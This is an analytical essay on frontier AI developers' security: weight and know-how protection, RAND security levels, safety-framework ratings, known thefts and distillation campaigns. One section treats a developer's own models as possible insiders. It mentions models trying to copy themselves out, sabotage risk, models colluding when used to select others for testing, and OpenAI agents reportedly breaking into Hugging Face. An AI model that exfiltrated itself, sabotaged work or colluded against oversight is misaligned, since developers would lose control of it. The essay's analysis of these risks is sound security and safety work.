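Know-how is harder to guard than weights mainly because a developer can't keep it in one place. RAND's recommendations for SL2 already include keeping weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. Know-how exists in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' heads, and many people need it to do their jobs. It may also be very simple. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

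The team consulted twenty experts in AI research, hardware and security, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It kept RAND's nine categories of attack and added six vectors, for a total of 44. The additions include former employees, people who draw information out of staff in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. They worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference. Such an employee does not clearly fit into a list of hostile groups like the one in ASL-3.

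RAND matches five levels of security for insights to the same five attacker tiers. Each level adds to the measures in the weight-security level of the same number, although a developer may reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold all of it.

| Insight security level | How the developer divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
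|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special division | Monitoring of important devices for intrusion |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Encrypted communications; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Insider-threat programme; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Strict travel policies; staff report relationships; soundproof rooms |
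| 5 | Nobody works across the top compartments | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, since these match ordinary good practice. This is a guess, because the study relied on experts and published literature and did not inspect any company's systems. The team thinks developers could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government help. Several experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

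Company commitments contain much less about know-how than about weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard concerns only the theft of weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme also protects other intellectual property, but that programme is not part of the standard. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included clearance levels and role-based permissions for "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings that govern a training run). It may therefore guard its methods well, but it hasn't promised in the standard to keep them from any particular attacker. xAI says it protects "critical model information", which may or may not include research methods. The clause of California's law that METR quotes is about unreleased weights.

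This omission may be reasonable. RAND takes no position on which insights a developer should keep secret, since publishing some of them may benefit science, and a safety framework need not protect a company's commercial advantage. The omission matters more when a company secures its weights to keep a rival from catching up, because the rival could also catch up by stealing the methods. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts one reported theft of this kind, in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. It suggests that developers consider extra protection for proprietary algorithms and training data as well as for models.

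### The developer's own models

AI tools inside a company create another way for secrets to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may accidentally show users material from compartments they aren't allowed to access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further and treats the model itself as a possible insider threat.

The essay concerns models that a developer uses internally and outsiders rarely examine. They include unreleased models, copies without safeguards, and copies that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Some have access to the systems on which the company trains and runs its models. If such a model acted against the company, for example by trying to copy itself elsewhere, it would already be inside many of the defences that an outside attacker must get through.

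The comparison with an employee is fair, because a model that runs code on research machines may well have the access that makes a person a "sophisticated" insider in Anthropic's footnote. Models can also do security work. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude was helping to review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, as part of its controls on repositories containing weights and security infrastructure. Some defences, such as limits on outgoing data, should work against both people and models. But RAND's attacker tiers are based on people, time and money, so they are little help in judging what a model could do from inside. DeepMind's levels are based on RAND's and have the same limitation.

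The break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can attack real computers. But OpenAI's agents were attacking another company, so the incident is only indirect evidence that a model would try to steal its own weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did not count the company's own models among the attackers, and its ASL-3 list contains only people and organisations. A separate requirement covered misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. Once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from such goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence had to cover the model's capabilities and alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, although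 it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Developers have good reason to treat their own models separately, because they can test and monitor them in ways that they can't test a criminal gang. But while the ASL-3 list roughly sets the level of attack by human thieves that the company's security must withstand, the affirmative case sets no such level for models. Anthropic also cited sabotage by AI systems as a reason for excluding human insiders from ASL-3, so it regarded the threat from its own models as serious but left it out of the security standard.

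OpenAI comes closer to including its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes a clause in the Preparedness Framework that requires safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached the Critical tier, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, even if the company never releases the model. The essay calls this an apparent exception among safety frameworks. The clause does not call the model an attacker, but *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised actions by the model as a danger.

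The essay still finds gaps in OpenAI's clause, which gives few details of the extra security and doesn't cover a model that falls short of Critical but is riskier than anything the company has released. A copy made for internal research might also reach Critical without undergoing the tests that would show it. The essay proposes that developers keep an inventory of all their internal models and automatically select the ones that need full testing. The riskier models would then get security able to stop at least RAND's OC4 attackers. The essay warns that developers who use AI to select models for testing should guard against the models colluding.

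## What scores do published ratings give developers for security?

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise to protect their model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that sixteen signatories had done so. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks.

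That score covers only weight security. Two other ratings, from the nonprofits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, count security as a small part of a broader score, so how well a company protects its weights may hardly change its total.

### Three questions about weights

The companies signed essentially the same eight commitments, ranging from adversarial testing to labelling AI-generated images. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. The third commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights. The companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and to run an insider threat detection programme consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

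Wang and colleagues turned these three clauses into three yes-or-no indicators in a rubric of thirty. Their criteria exclude general good practice. A company's security controls must protect the weights in particular, so ordinary cloud security does not count. Its insider programme must relate to its models or AI services. Its access limits must apply to the weights themselves, not only to code or data.

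The team accepted only what companies had deliberately published about themselves by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company received a 1 if its documents showed that it met the criterion, and a 0 if they fell short or the search found none, so the score depends on what companies disclose. Two authors separately marked every company. They agreed on 363 of 480 marks across the whole rubric, or about 76 per cent, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

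Five companies passed at least one of the three indicators:

| Company | Controls specific to weights | Insider threat programme | Access to weights limited by job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0% |

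The evidence behind the passes is brief. OpenAI described research environments built to protect its weights and a service called AccessManager that controls which employees can use sensitive resources. Microsoft wrote, in an update for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, that it applies security controls specific to its models and logs access requests to spot anomalies. Anthropic was the only company to report an insider risk programme as part of its security standard.

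Many of the failures were near misses. Inflection restricted access to data and code but did not mention weights. Cohere pointed to SOC 2, a general audit standard for companies that handle customers' data. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to clients, but neither clearly said that it used them on its own models. Meta repeated its commitment to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started.

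Google's and Cohere's marks on access are hard to reconcile. Google passed because it gives access only to staff who need it for business purposes, though the document cited is about its production services in general. Cohere had published a similar sentence about its cloud infrastructure but failed, on the ground that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Unless Google's document contains more about weights than the paper's short justification mentions, both should have failed. Removing Google's point would lower the average from 17 to 15 per cent.

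### Where the 17 per cent comes from

Sixteen companies and three indicators make 48 marks. The companies earned eight of them, and 8 ÷ 48 is 16.7 per cent.

The paper also contains a second count, which gives 22.9 per cent. In the detailed table for Palantir, Wang and colleagues give the company all three passes by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. Those passes would raise the total from 8 to 11 of 48 and reduce the number of companies on zero from eleven to ten. But both summary tables show zeros for Palantir, the text lists it among the eleven companies that scored nothing, and its overall score of 36.7 per cent (11 of 30 indicators) is correct only without the default passes. The published results therefore rest on eight passes, and 17 per cent is the right figure. A company with no frontier weights to guard should arguably neither pass nor fail,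 but leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18 per cent, which is almost the same.

The choice of the other companies affects the average much more. All eight passes went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that then consisted of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six earned 8 of 18 possible marks, or 44 per cent, and the remaining ten companies earned none. Some of the ten do not build large models as their main business, and Wang and colleagues write that the weight commitment made little sense for such signatories. The 17 per cent average includes companies like Adobe and Salesforce, so it understates the score of frontier developers. Their 44 per cent is still poor, since only one of the six reported an insider programme for its models.

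Published weights also make the zeros harder to interpret. The team judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. Meta's was Llama 3.3 and Stability AI's was Stable Diffusion 3.5, and anyone could download the weights of either. The White House commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta presumably had unreleased models that needed protection, so its zero may be deserved, but its flagship is a poor model to judge that by.

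Three of the thirty indicators cover weight security, so it makes up a tenth of the overall score. A company could therefore disclose nothing about it and still score 90 per cent. Meta scored zero on weight security and 67 per cent overall. Weight security was the lowest-scoring of the eight commitments, but dropping its three indicators raises the average across all companies only from 52 to 56 per cent. The highest-scoring commitment was labelling AI-generated audio and images, at 92 per cent, partly because companies whose flagship models produce neither passed by default.

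A pass doesn't show how strong a company's protection is. Calder, the invented developer with the forgotten copy of its weights, could pass all three indicators.

The marks are also dated. Anthropic lost its third point because the team found no adequate evidence of access limits by the end of 2024. Five months later, the company described its approval system for access to the weights. It would probably now earn that point and get full marks.

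### Marks for written frameworks

SaferAI, which specialises in risk management for AI, rates what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) marked twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 marks comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic had the highest total at 34 per cent and Cohere the lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

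The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers finding what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

Security falls under risk treatment, where it is called containment measures. Stelling and colleagues define these as "information security controls to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration". Self-exfiltration means a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Risk treatment also includes deployment measures, such as filters and user monitoring, which prevent misuse of a model that the company still controls. When containment or deployment measures are not enough, assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Risk treatment includes continuous monitoring as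 well, because a defence that works when a model is released may fail against a later method of attack.

Under the standard behind the criteria, companies should link their safeguards to risks through "if-then" pairs. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's result on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works. If the model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguard must meet the control threshold. The company should explain why meeting the control threshold would keep the remaining risk acceptable, and should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't meet that threshold.

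For weight security, a company could define the control threshold by the kind of attacker its security must stop. For example, it might promise that any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen will have security that can stop RAND's OC3 tier, meaning criminal gangs and single insiders. Google DeepMind's recommended RAND levels already have roughly this form, while OpenAI's six headings for High models leave an outsider much less to measure.

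SaferAI's most quoted finding is about how well companies could score by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion, then calculated the score of a hypothetical framework with all of those marks. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Group of criteria | Peer ceiling | Median company | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
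| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment, including security | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 |
| All criteria | 51% | 18% | 33 |

A framework combining the best clauses that companies have already published would score 51 per cent overall, almost three times the median. For risk treatment alone, it would score 54 per cent, about two and a half times the median. The typical company could therefore raise its score substantially by adopting its competitors' clauses, and their publication weakens any claim that such clauses are impractical. But the combined framework would still miss about half the marks, because much of what SaferAI was looking for was not yet in any company's framework.

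The group's ceiling of 54 per cent combines the best marks on different criteria, so it is not the ceiling for security. A company with excellent misuse filters could set the best mark on some criteria while another company set it on containment.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much security counts toward the overall score. The overall ceiling is the unweighted average of the four group ceilings, (75 + 54 + 47 + 28) ÷ 4 = 51, so each group appears to make up a quarter of the total. Containment is in the same group as filters, assurance and monitoring, so a company with flawless security commitments could gain well under 25 points for them.

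Several of the broader findings apply to developers' security promises. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them in advance. Anthropic made this kind of promise with its unwritten ASL-4 standard. They also point out that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lead them all to weaken their standards together. The developers' escape clauses create the same danger for security. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether promised controls exist on the servers.

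Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that scoring involves judgement. They say they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. This matters when comparing which attackers companies plan for, because two companies can both commit to containment while one plans for amateurs and the other for intelligence services.

The 2025 scores predate the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI also keeps an online ranking, which it updated as recently as July 2026.

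### A letter grade with little security in it

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the ratings. The institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, governance and preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and graded the domains in their areas of expertise. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. It used the US grading scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

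None of the 37 indicators is named for information security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems, for example by testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. These tests don't measure how hard a model would be to steal, though they may show that it would be worth stealing, since a model that finds flaws in other people's software is valuable to a spy.

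A few other indicators are related to security but don't measure it directly. One covers rewards for people who report safety problems in how a model behaves. Another measures whether a developer prevents fine-tuning, a form of further training, from removing a model's safeguards. That protection could slow down a thief who already had the weights. A third covers how companies detect and control misaligned models during internal use, which might help against a model that tried to copy itself.

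The index addresses theft through its Safety Frameworks domain. The institute took that domain's four indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades. The Risk Treatment indicator measures whether companies have comprehensive safeguards "across containment, deployment safeguards, and affirmative safety assurance", with continuous monitoring. SaferAI uses "containment" to mean information security.

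Containment has very little effect on the final grade. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each expert chooses them. If an expert weights the four indicators equally, and the three kinds of safeguard within Risk Treatment equally, containment makes up 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/72, of the overall grade, which is about 1.4 per cent. A company that improved its containment from an F to an A would then gain 4.0 ÷ 72, or 0.06 of a point, while neighbouring grades are at least 0.3 apart. An expert concerned only with theft could give containment more weight, but no more than the whole domain's one-sixth share of the overall grade.

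| Company | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The grades in the first column are the closest thing to a security rating, but they cover much else. Anthropic's B-, for example, covers how it identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility, as well as how it promises to contain its models. The low grades at the bottom partly reflect missing documents. The index's executive summary calls on Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Without one, the experts have little to grade.

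In its summary, the institute does not recommend that any company protect its weights better. It asks Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause, OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding its safety advisers, and DeepMind to make clear who can halt a deployment. It also asks several companies for measurable thresholds, which could improve their security commitments, among other things.

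The institute kept 35 indicators from the Winter 2025 edition so that readers could compare companies over time, and added two for Summer 2026, on companies' responses to serious incidents and on military use of AI. A change in a company's overall grade between the editions is therefore weak evidence that its security has changed. xAI, for instance, fell from a D to an F overall, and the summary criticises it for gaps in its tests of dangerous capabilities and for thresholds that don't bind its decisions about deployment.

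The experts used evidence that the institute had gathered by 3 June 2026. That cutoff came after Anthropic had rewritten its policy, but before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack.

### Attackers in the ratings

The White House rubric names one kind of attacker, the insider, and does not grade companies on how capable an insider they can stop. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a company had an insider threat programme, so Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from its ASL-3 standard would not have changed its mark. The other two indicators don't distinguish between a hobbyist, a criminal gang and an intelligence service.

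SaferAI's definition of containment covers theft by people and escape by the model itself, whereas Anthropic's list of ASL-3 attackers leaves out the developer's own models. SaferAI's definition does not specify how skilled or well resourced either kind of attacker would be, so the thresholds that each company writes for itself determine how strong an attacker its defences must stop. The Future of Life Institute uses the same categories, and its description of Risk Treatment does not mention attackers.

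Stein-Perlman's 2025 posts on AI Lab Watch deal much more directly with which attackers a developer's commitments cover. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and his second site, AISafetyClaims.org, on 1 September. Anthropic dropped its requirement to protect against states after both dates, so the rater who paid most attention to attackers had not yet judged the largest change in which attackers a developer promises to stop.

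## How does developers' actual security compare with the attackers they face?

People who have estimated AI companies' actual security place most developers around RAND's SL2 or SL3. A company in that range could keep out a lone professional hacker and perhaps a criminal gang, but not an intelligence service that wanted its weights. These estimates are informed guesses, since none of the people who made them reports having inspected the companies' systems.

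### Guesses at a security level

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, was one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team before he left the company in 2022. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) offered a guess about most AI companies. He had discussed RAND's levels with people still writing the report that defined them. He said his comments on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding, and that its security team had grown to a few dozen people since he left.

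Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the draft standard for SL5, made a similar estimate fifteen months later. In her talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) said that no company had stated its level publicly and that the figure was her own. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which advises AI companies, according to her Foresight Institute profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. She therefore probably hears more about companies' defences than someone who only reads their policies. Her group also exists to promote stronger security, so she has some reason to see the present level as too low.

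In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman judged companies individually from published documents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the most recent estimate, which covers frontier developers as a group.

| Date | Source | Companies | Estimated level | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most AI labs | Between SL2 and SL3 | "Informed guess" |
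| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most frontier labs | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4, and some much lower | Her own estimation |
| 2025 | Stein-Perlman | OpenAI | Slightly above SL2 | A guess |
| 2025 | Stein-Perlman | Google DeepMind | SL2 | The company's own claim, which he found credible |
| 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier developers as a group | Broadly SL3 | None given |

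Stein-Perlman gave no level for xAI or Anthropic, although he doubted what both had claimed about stopping non-state thieves.

Developers may have gained about half a level in two years, as the table suggests, but the estimates are too rough to establish this. They cover different sets of companies, and Ladish thought security might vary quite a bit from one company to another. He guessed that most labs were fairly secure against opportunistic attackers, but not fully secure against well-resourced groups without state backing. All the estimates put developers as a group below SL4, the level at which protection against routine state operations begins.

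Some details in the same sources fit poorly with the security levels given. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. RAND's recommendations for SL2 rule this out, so a company that allowed it had not fully met SL2.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. None of these was a theft of weights, and using a model through someone else's access is very different from copying it. But the April incident involved the misuse of a trusted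 outsider's access, which is one of the things SL3 is supposed to prevent.

The essay calls this evidence of "a low baseline security posture", although it puts the industry at SL3. It also credits Anthropic with measures that RAND expects only at SL4. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. Another is a limit on how fast data can leave, though Anthropic enforced it through its network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. So a company can have some SL4 defences alongside gaps that belong at SL2. Because a thief will look for the gaps, an average level tends to overstate the company's security.

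### What thieves are known to have taken

Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. In 2024, RAND counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two. The cases made public in 2026 mostly involve people, documents and conversations rather than weights.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had evidence that he meant to plant more devices, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

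Investigators later found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Key4biz's Italian news report *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government. If the allegations are true, an employee used a small recorder to take a large amount of confidential discussion out of a leading developer, without needing access to the model weights.

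The Times also reported that a Google employee with links to China took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data-centre network. Thiergart's talk mentions a Chinese engineer who left Google with over 500 documents on chip design, which is probably the same case. Other approaches failed. In one, a woman struck up a conversation with a Google AI engineer in a New York gym, claimed to come from a town near his, and turned up the next day near his hotel. He told Google's security team, which concluded that she was very probably a spy.

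A member of that team said that suspected "honey traps", in which someone seduces or befriends a target to get secrets, had nearly doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at AI staff. This is one employee's account of suspicions, and nervous staff will report more of them. A broader American count rose by only about 7 per cent, to about 2,900 foreign attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year. That count comes from the agency that oversees security at cleared companies and universities, few of which build frontier models.

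Hackers have also targeted people close to the companies. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that, according to the security company Proofpoint, hackers aligned with China tried to steal AI policy experts' logins by posing as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official.

These cases are good evidence that spies and thieves are interested in AI developers, but weak evidence about the weights, though they do show attackers using routes that depend on people. ASL-3 makes its largest exceptions for those routes.

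### Thefts from governments and large companies

Ladish put more weight on what states have stolen elsewhere. His first example was the F-35, an American fighter aircraft whose designs and other intellectual property cost more than $50 billion. He said China stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure companies in the project and moving from them into other companies. The American government had strong reasons to protect the designs, but it depended on a long chain of contractors. AI developers also depend on a long chain of suppliers, since they buy hardware, use software that other people maintain, and often keep weights in data centres they don't own.

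In his second example, Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including the forms where security clearance applicants list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but some of its officers posed as diplomats, and the hackers could identify them by looking for diplomats who should have had clearance records but did not. The United States had to withdraw agents from several countries.

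Ladish's third example is a tool that NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold to governments. The tool took over an iPhone as soon as a message reached it, without the owner clicking on anything. The message then deleted itself, and the phone became a recording device. A government that could not develop such an attack could buy one, so its own technical talent is a poor guide to the attacks it can carry out.

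Ladish's last example was Lapsus$, a loose non-state group made up largely of teenagers by his account. In 2022 it broke into the chip designer Nvidia and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. It also stole source code from Microsoft and hacked Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. The group got in by tricking people and then moved through the networks. It used no zero-days, the unknown software flaws that advanced attackers collect. Ladish treated Lapsus$ as the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, so his estimate implied that many AI developers in 2024 could not count on stopping it.

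Ladish's four examples show that a determined state can still steal from a wealthy organisation with a strong motive to protect itself. They don't give a success rate, because Ladish chose them as illustrations and nobody has a list of the failed attempts. Some of the stolen material was also easier to steal than a frontier model, which is terabytes in size.

Ladish thought advanced states could get into almost any target but could not steal everything they wanted, because a new zero-day can cost millions of dollars and using it risks exposing it. Once a defender notices the attack, software makers fix the flaw and the attacker has to find another. States therefore ration their best tools. In his example, a company ranked four-hundredth on China's list of targets might manage with SL4, while one near the top would need SL5. He thought it realistic that top states would give the leading AI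 companies high priority.

### What a lack of known thefts can show

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Ladish nevertheless said in 2024 that he expected states had already taken weights and other crucial intellectual property. He reasoned that defences were weak and that states are seldom caught.

He said that most state intrusions are never detected, citing leaked records of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service. Most of the organisations on its target lists never appear in public reports of hacking. But the NSA is among the most skilled agencies in the world, so other countries' hackers may leave more traces, and some of the organisations on its lists may never have been breached.

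The strength of a clean public record as evidence against thefts by states depends on how likely each theft is to become public. Suppose each theft has a chance *d* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is then (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* is 10 per cent, three thefts would all stay hidden 73 per cent of the time, ten 35 per cent and thirty only 4 per cent. A clean record would then be strong evidence against dozens of thefts but very weak evidence against two or three, and one theft is enough to lose control of a model. If *d* is 50 per cent, even three thefts would all stay hidden only 12.5 per cent of the time.

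Nobody knows *d* for model weights. Their size raises it, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a stolen document. Limits on outgoing data, such as Anthropic's, raise it further. But an intelligence service can run a stolen model privately for years, and a developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it. The thefts also may not be independent. If a blind spot in a company's monitoring hid one theft, it would probably hide the next, and the lack of reported thefts would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

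The lack of known thefts is more informative about criminals. Lapsus$ boasted of its thefts, a gang that wants a ransom has to contact its victim, and a model that thieves publish or sell widely is likely to be recognised. A lack of such cases is fair evidence that gangs have rarely got hold of frontier weights. It doesn't show that the defences would stop them, since gangs may have preferred targets that are easier to turn into money.

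States may have held back for their own reasons. Perhaps a company that wants the abilities of a rival's model could get many of them more cheaply by asking the model questions.

### Copying a model through its answers

This method is called distillation. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use. RAND included this kind of imitation in its 2024 list of attack vectors, but securing the weights doesn't prevent it, because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

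In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the firms extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but their summary does not say that the government ordered it.

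The agencies describe how the firms got access despite American companies' regional restrictions:

- They sent requests through cloud providers, and through resellers that automatically obscure who the user is.
- They used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
- When one route was blocked, their software switched to another, and it checked the quality of the answers for signs that the American company was interfering.

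None of this requires breaking into a server. In RAND's terms, the firms have far more money and staff than a criminal gang, but they used those resources to buy subscriptions and disguise traffic.

The same month, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent sent nearly three million exchanges a day. That averages up to about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which no human user would produce.

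Other campaigns would be harder to detect. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. Because this traffic consists of real users' questions, its content offers few signs of distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but sees a more elusive problem in firms that buy other people's conversations with a model, which involves no contact with the developer.

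These are accusations by American agencies and by a company that competes with the accused. China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. The agencies write in the advisory that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025. Those two models can't have contributed to the original R1, so the agencies must either mean later versions or have the dates wrong. An error here wouldn't undermine the general charge, which Anthropic's figures independently support for some of the same firms.

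The agencies recommend three defences, which are watching for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, sharing intelligence among model providers and cloud platforms, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. With the last measure, a company that wrongly suspects a paying customer will give that customer worse answers.

Distilling a model gives an attacker less than stealing its weights. The distiller gets a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and has to supply the computing power to train it. It can also train only on outputs the developer allows. If filters block answers about pathogens, the training data will contain few of them, whereas a thief could run the weights without filters. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a state that wants a developer's unreleased research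 model still has to steal it. Good access to released models may therefore have reduced the temptation to steal weights so far, but the temptation should grow as developers keep their most capable models to themselves.

### Attacker tiers and AI assistance

RAND's 2024 attacker tiers are defined partly by head count and budget, but AI weakens the link between a group's size and what it can do. If OC3 means ten experienced hackers with a million dollars, OC3 attackers are becoming more capable, and defences built to SL3 may stop fewer of them. If OC3 means a level of ability, the definition still works, but more groups qualify for OC4. Either way, a developer that has prepared only for criminals is worse off. Nevo, who led RAND's work, expects AI models to increasingly empower "less-resourced adversaries".

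The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures part of this change. The institute's staff gave models hacking tasks graded by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 the best completed about half, and one model became the first to complete any of the expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. The institute also estimated how long each task would take a human expert. The length of task that models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

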